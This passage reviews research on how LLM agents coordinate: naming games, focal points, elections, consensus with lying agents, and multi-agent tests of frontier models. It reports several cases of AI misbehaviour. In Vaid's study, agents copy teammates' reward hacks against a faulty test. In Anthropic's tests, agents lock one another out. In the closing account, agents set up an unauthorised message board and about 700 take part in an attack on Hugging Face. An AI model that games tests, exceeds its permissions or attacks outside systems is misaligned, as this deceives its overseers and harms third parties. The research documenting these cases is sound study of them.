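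In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this narrowing is a standard part of the naming game, and that the open question is how pairs that settle on different names come to share one. They asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The best strategy against a single partner is to keep the first successful name forever, but agents that did this would leave the group divided. Agents following a memorised script also would not give in to a committed minority, or abandon an agreed name as Llama 3.1 did.

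The reply is convincing about which name the agents settle on, because general knowledge of coordination games favours neither Q nor M. It is less convincing about why the agents try to match at all. They may well have learned to do so from descriptions of similar games, although the points they earn would also be enough to explain it.

Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve other models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found a different shortcut. When all agents saw the ten names in the same order, they agreed quickly because they already favoured the same names. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still agreed reliably but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had randomised the order from the start, so this shortcut cannot explain their results.

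### Agreeing at the first attempt

Agents in the naming game can correct a mismatch at their next meeting. Matching in a single attempt, with no history and no messages, is harder. Two players who each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random have a 1% chance of matching. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the reward, and each player expects the other to notice them too.

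In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the seven models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, several of which depended on cultural associations. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' performance to the human level or above. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is useless for coordinating when each player sees the list in a different order.

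Copies of one model have an advantage in agreeing without discussion, because they tend to favor the same options. At temperature zero and with identical prompts, they should make the same choice every time, just as the two deterministic machines on a wire always do.

### Who gets the goal?

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had copies of a model choose a winner from among themselves. Two to six simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid each had to reach a different goal, and there were as many goals as robots. Each robot's own copy of the model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal, each copy independently named the robot that should have it. If all the copies named the same robot, it took the goal and the others moved on to their next choices. Otherwise they tried once more,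 and after a second failure the simulation picked a winner at random.

All robots in a conflict received the same payoff, which was higher the sooner the last of them would arrive. In one example, R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both name R1. R1 needs 3 steps to reach G and R2 needs 8 to reach H, so the payoff is −8.
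- Both name R2. R2 needs 4 steps to reach G and R1 needs 5 to reach H, so the payoff is −5.
- Each names itself. Both go for G, and a penalty of 6 is added to the longer distance of 4, giving −10.
- Each names the other. Nobody takes G, and a penalty of 3 is added to the longer distance to H, giving −11.

Naming R2 is best for both, even though R1 is closer to G. The team compares the result with a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In the worst equilibrium here, R1 names itself with probability 3/4 and R2 names R1 with probability 5/8. The average payoff is −8.75, and the robots agree only 56% of the time.

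Sinishaw and colleagues ran seven small open models on 100 maps, five times each. This produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of them between two robots. The table compares the average number of steps until all robots had arrived with the result of a fixed rule that always gives the goal to the robot with the lowest number:

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps, fixed rule | Steps, models choose |
|---|---|---|---|
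| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment takes 13.17 steps on average. Letting the models choose also reduced the number of runs in which the robots failed to finish within 100 steps, from 37 to 9. Qwen2.5-VL agreed almost as often as the Gemma models, but its teams were slower because its initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts.

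Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that focal points may explain the agreement. In the R1 and R2 example, however, the copies do not need a focal point, because the payoffs already determine the best answer. Copies of a short program that chose the highest payoff, and the lower number in a tie, would agree every time.

The robots are not anonymous either. They have names and different distances to travel, so the symmetry is broken before the models choose. Like other named agents, they can elect one robot by agreeing on its name. The names also allow them to disagree, because the models ran at temperature zero and the prompts in a conflict differed only in which robot was answering. Without that difference, the copies should all have given the same answer, but no robot would have known whether it was the winner.

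### When copies have to differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of problem in single-round games without messages. The researchers told each of 13 models that the other players were copies of itself. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, 0 the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and −1 the worst possible result.

Most models did well when the two copies had to choose the same action. When the copies had to choose different actions, several open models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. Knowing that the other player reasons identically helps a copy match the other's choice, but doesn't help it choose a different one.

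The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that required different actions. Exact copies choosing independently between two actions would pick different ones at most half the time, so something must have distinguished the copies. Most likely it was their roles as Player 1 and Player 2, which a capable model can use as names.

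The researchers also tested the open models in games between teams of two or three copies, but left out the frontier models because of the cost. Nearly all scores fell below the Nash level when the models had three actions to choose from.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents may also copy one another when nobody asks them to agree. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using reward hacking (passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it). The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents from six models, about 80% of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular test inputs and to report a task they could not complete.

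Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether it had been accepted. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that passing the tests they could see was enough for acceptance.

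Agents might copy a cheat from the record because its label implies permission or because its code shows them how to pass. Vaid tested this by keeping the code and changing the label. With a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

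Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after it first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone does not prove copying, because an agent that cheats early can also influence its neighbours. The experiments with planted records are stronger evidence, since Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

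The cheat spreads much like a value in an epidemic, but honest agents can slow it. When they posted warnings in the networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams with an unlabelled cheat, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings had much less effect once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

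Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the task, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

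## Language models that discuss, vote and elect

LLM agents that can write to one another can settle a question in more ways than agents that can only pick a letter or rank goals. They can suggest a rule, argue for a candidate or hold a vote. Researchers usually give them a task but no algorithm for solving it, so the agents must also agree on how to decide.

### Elections among agents with names

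*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies of a model on five standard problems, including election and consensus. The agents work in synchronised rounds and can message only their neighbours. Election and consensus each last 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the network's diameter, so any two agents have time to exchange messages through those between them. At the end of the election task, each agent states whether it is the leader, and the group succeeds only if exactly one says yes. At the end of the consensus task, each agent chooses 0 or 1, and all the choices must match.

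These agents are not anonymous, because each prompt gives the agent a unique first name. The prompt also contains the neighbours' names, the number of agents and the number of rounds. The agents could therefore elect a leader by each passing on the alphabetically first name it has seen until the rounds run out.

Choosing the rule is the part of the anonymous problem that remains. The agents run the same model on nearly the same prompt, and none of them is in charge of choosing between "first in the alphabet" and, say, "most neighbours". They must agree on a rule before they can elect anyone. Copies of one model may independently choose the same rule, which would make discussion unnecessary.

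The table gives the share of runs in which each model's groups succeeded:

| Model | Consensus | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 99% | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% |
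| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% |

Eight of the ten models did worse at election than at consensus, and none did better, although some of the gaps are within the margin of error. If agents ignored all messages and each said yes with probability 1/*n*, they would produce exactly one leader in about 40% of runs. Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse.

The consensus task is easier than most versions of the problem. The agents receive no inputs, so there is no validity condition, and a program that always answered 0 would score 100%. Copies of one model can succeed without any discussion if they tend to choose the same digit.

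Larger groups did worse. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in groups of 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 its success rate was close to zero on all five problems. A run fails if even one agent is wrong. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of answering correctly, all the agents in a group of 16 would be correct 85% of the time, but in a group of 100 only 37% of the time.

The transcripts contain several kinds of failure. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed their own strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what other agents told them. In one group of four agents, all linked to one another, an agent announced in the last round that the network was a star with itself at the centre. Two of the other three accepted this, although they had already worked out the true shape.

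In another run, the agents had to choose groups so that no two neighbours were in the same one. An agent called Henry told its neighbours that its priority was 42 and asked for theirs. In its private reasoning, Henry described the standard method of breaking symmetry with random numbers, and the neighbours understood the idea without an explanation. But two of them picked 17. Copies of a model tend to favour the same options, so numbers that agents make up are less reliable for telling them apart than numbers from a random-number generator. These agents already had unique names, which they could have ranked instead.

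### Agreeing on a number from 0 to 50

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) sets a harder consensus task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a proposal and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus is valid if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

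Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without dishonest agents ended in valid consensus. Groups of Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

A fixed rule, such as adopting the smallest number proposed, would solve this task almost immediately, because every agent sees every proposal. The prompt instead told agents to look at what most of the others were proposing. This helps little at the start, because in a group of eight the numbers are all different more than half the time. Being willing to give way isn't enough either, because two agents that adopt each other's numbers in the same round still disagree.

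The wording of the prompt also affected the results. With Qwen3-14B, 75.4% of groups succeeded when the prompt stated that all agents were honest. When it warned that some might be malicious, 59.1% did, and they took about twice as long, although no malicious agents were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents. A single liar made the success rate collapse. The liars could not impersonate other agents or send different messages to different recipients, so they were weaker than the Byzantine processes assumed in the one-third bound.

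Most failed runs lost liveness by reaching the 50-round limit. Groups rarely violated safety by stopping while they still disagreed or by settling on a number that no honest agent had started with. The stopping vote makes this pattern more likely, because agents have no reason to end the game while they can see that proposals differ.

No algorithm could guarantee valid consensus in the games with liars. A liar can behave exactly like an honest agent that started with some number, and the group may choose that number. However, this limit explains few of the failures, because the groups seldom agreed on an invalid number and usually failed to agree at all.

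### Why the two results differ

The best models in the AgentsNet tests agreed in every run, while fewer than half of the groups playing the number game did. The tasks differ in several ways:

- The agents choose between two values in one and 51 in the other.
- Agents in the number game start with different numbers, and most have to give theirs up. A compromise such as the average usually doesn't count, because nobody started with it.
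- The AgentsNet agents answer after a fixed number of rounds. In the number game, two thirds of the agents must also recognise that they agree and vote to stop.
- The two Qwen models are much smaller than the best models in the other test.

A third experiment suggests that model size is not the whole explanation. Anand and Pappas also asked agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but accepted any common number and stopped every run after a fixed number of rounds. Their model, Llama 3.2 3B, is smaller than both Qwen models, yet groups of 15 honest agents agreed in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. The easier rules probably helped, and the prompt may have too, since it told agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. None of the three teams varied the rules one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

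### Putting a filter around the model

Anand and Pappas mainly wanted to find out whether LLM agents benefit from the filter that protects averaging agents. An ordinary program removes the *F* highest and *F* lowest proposals, and the model reads the rest before making its own proposal. The agents remember only the previous round.

Without the filter, a few liars often prevented agreement. With two liars, groups agreed in 80% of runs at a temperature of 0.3, 10% at 0.5 and none at 0.7. When the number of rounds varied instead, they agreed in 40% of runs with 10 rounds, 70% with 20 and 20% with 30. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so chance may explain much of this variation. With six or nine liars, groups almost never agreed, and extra rounds did not help.

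With the filter set to the exact number of liars, nearly all groups agreed. This result is more reliable, because the main comparison used 30 runs for each number of liars and the difference was large. The filter also worked when the team set it for six liars but included fewer:

| Actual liars | Agreed without filter | Agreed with filter for six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
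| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helps even when no agents lie, which suggests that it does more than remove lies. When it discards six proposals from each end of a list of about 15, only two or three from the middle remain. All the agents then read almost the same few numbers, so they have little to disagree about.

The filter kept working even when a third or more of the agents were liars. This is consistent with the one-third bound, which means only that some set of liars can prevent agreement. The liars in this experiment followed a weak strategy. Some were prompted to propose numbers near 50 and others to propose numbers near 0, which are the numbers the filter removes. They did not know about the filter, and each sent the same number to everyone. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range.

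The guarantee for averaging agents also does not fully apply to language models. An averaging agent must stay within the range of the numbers left after filtering, but a language model that reads those numbers can still propose one outside that range. The high success rate therefore reflects how this model behaved, and another model or prompt might do worse.

The team also tried a network in which not every agent was linked to every other. They checked every possible division of the agents and confirmed that the network met the exact condition for filtering with up to four liars. Groups on this network usually agreed even without the filter, so adding it made little difference.

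### When a majority changes its mind

In Paxos, a value that a majority has accepted is final, but LLM agents that discuss a problem may change their answers after a majority has formed. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three agents and a mathematical problem. Two answer 17 because of an arithmetic mistake, and the third correctly answers 13. After they read one another's reasoning, one of the first two corrects its mistake, so the majority answer becomes 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

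One experiment measured how often agents revise their answers by pairing a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. On 90 problems from a mathematics competition, Llama changed its answer 70 times after seeing DeepSeek's reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%. DeepSeek changed its answer ten times and improved from 70% to 72%. On 100 questions from a general knowledge test, Llama changed 64 answers and DeepSeek changed one.

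Ruan and colleagues therefore built Aegean, a protocol that lets a user set how many agents must agree on an answer and for how many rounds in a row. Suppose both numbers are two. If two of three agents answer 17 in the first round but two answer 13 in the second, the count of rounds starts again. If two still answer 13 in the third round, Aegean returns 13. It can also cancel the work of slow agents once enough others agree. In the team's tests, this made it between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

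Aegean has a leader that collects the answers and sends them out for the next round. The agents elect the leader much as Raft servers do. Each agent has a unique identifier, so a candidate can check that its votes come from different agents. An ordinary program runs the election without any influence from the language models, which only work on the problem.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent that sees several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own measurements contradict this assumption. DeepSeek solved 70% of the competition problems by itself, so Llama should have solved at least 70% after seeing DeepSeek's solutions, but it solved only 54%. Discussion improved Llama's answers a great deal, but it does not guarantee that the agents keep the best answer.

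### Labels that several agents share

Agents running models from different companies increasingly work together, and their prompts may mention which model each one runs. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested how this information affects an election. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents came from three, four or five families of open models, such as Gemma and Qwen. In every round, each agent voted for a leader and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. No agent had any reason to prefer a leader from its own family.

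The agents did better when they could not see the family names:

| Agents | Elected a leader, no labels | Elected a leader, labels | Average rounds, no labels | Average rounds, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |

Groups with labels also generated about 80% more text. Labels affected success more in a second game, in which agents repeatedly voted to remove one agent until only a few were left. With 12 agents, 82.5% of groups without labels reached the target in time, compared with 50% of groups with labels.

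Del Giudice and colleagues recorded which agents adopted the votes of those who wrote to them, and used a standard method to find clusters in this network of influence. They measured how well the clusters matched the model families, on a scale where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Without labels, scores in the two games ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the elections and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game.

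Agents might have recognised and preferred the writing style of their own model, so the team shuffled the labels. A Qwen agent could then read in its prompt that it was a Gemma agent. The clusters mostly followed the false labels. When asked which family they belonged to, agents with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their real family in 11%. The clusters also formed when the team replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, so the companies' reputations can't be the main cause.

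In theory, extra labels should do no harm, since a program can ignore them. They should even help, because electing a leader requires differences between agents. But a label that several agents share cannot identify one of them. In a group of twelve with three agents from each model family, the rule "a Qwen agent leads" leaves three candidates.

The agents also had unique names. Their prompts called them agent_0, agent_1 and so on, with or without the family labels. The groups without labels were therefore not anonymous, and they did not need labels to elect a leader. If every agent had voted for agent_0 at the start, the election would have ended after one round.

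The agents had no such rule, and the labels gave them competing ideas about whom to support. In a group of twelve, a candidate needs nine votes, so a family of three can't elect anyone by itself. If the agents first back candidates from their own families, some then have to be persuaded to switch. In the ninth round of one election, a Qwen model labelled Gemma was still urging others to join a "unified GPT front" against a "Qwen-led coalition".

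The labels also lowered the accuracy of a group's decisions. In another test, each group elected a leader, whose answer to a difficult science question counted as the group's answer. Groups of nine agents answered 82% of the questions correctly without labels and 75% with them. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but not from the software that manages the group.

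### What frontier models do

All these experiments used models that are small or have since been surpassed, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of several stronger models, in which agents had to divide up work, share resources or make a joint decision. The tests did not include a standard election or consensus problem.

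Copies of a strong model still tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them created separate code branches with exactly the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests got 117 jobs accepted. Deterministic machines on a ring face the same difficulty. Random waiting times like those in Raft might have spread out the requests.

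Agents that had time to communicate could take on different roles. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned areas found 21. The group used about four times as much text and could search more widely. Within the assigned areas, the two methods were about equally efficient.

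A group can agree on the wrong option. Anthropic tested groups of four agents, giving each agent some facts that all four shared and some that only it had. The shared facts favoured the worse of two options, but the private facts together showed that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the main difficulty was getting the private facts into the discussion and persuading the other agents to take them seriously.

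Agents with conflicting instructions had more trouble agreeing. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents often assumed the others were sabotaging their work and began to interfere in return. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out and was left in control without any agreement. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

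### How working teams get a leader

Designers of agent teams usually avoid an election by appointing a leader, which breaks the symmetry from outside the group. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent in the programming tool Claude Code that gives tasks to teammates working in parallel. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people set the strategy and Claude carries out the work.

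Appointing a leader does not by itself make a team effective. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, one prompt named an agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Another assigned the agents to teams with fixed roles, and a third only told them to form teams and work together. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were poor.

Some agents have also become leaders without being appointed or elected. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how one agent set up a message board without permission and about 1,200 agents came to share it. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

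The agents on the board chose their own names. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task found the board and picked a similar name that would distinguish it from the founder. The difference in timing was enough to separate the two, because the later agent could read what the founder had written. Elsewhere on the board, agents that discovered they had identical tasks formed teams with their "exact duplicates".

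The founder gave the newcomer its research and named it as successor. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the founder's computing budget was running out, and the successor had more resources. The successor saw that the agents were duplicating one another's work and began to assign tasks. Many of the agents that received tasks passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to the successor.

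The successor, which Axios calls the new boss, was never the only leader. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% early on to about 5% as other coordinators became more important. METR warns that these percentages are uncertain because AI models classified the messages. One of the other coordinators gained its position after becoming the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

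With several coordinators, the agents needed other ways to avoid interfering with one another. They marked shared resources with an owner and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These conventions did not always work, and some disagreements turned into open conflict. By the morning of July 12, the runs of all the central coordinators METR identified had ended, as had many other runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped the agents with their test.
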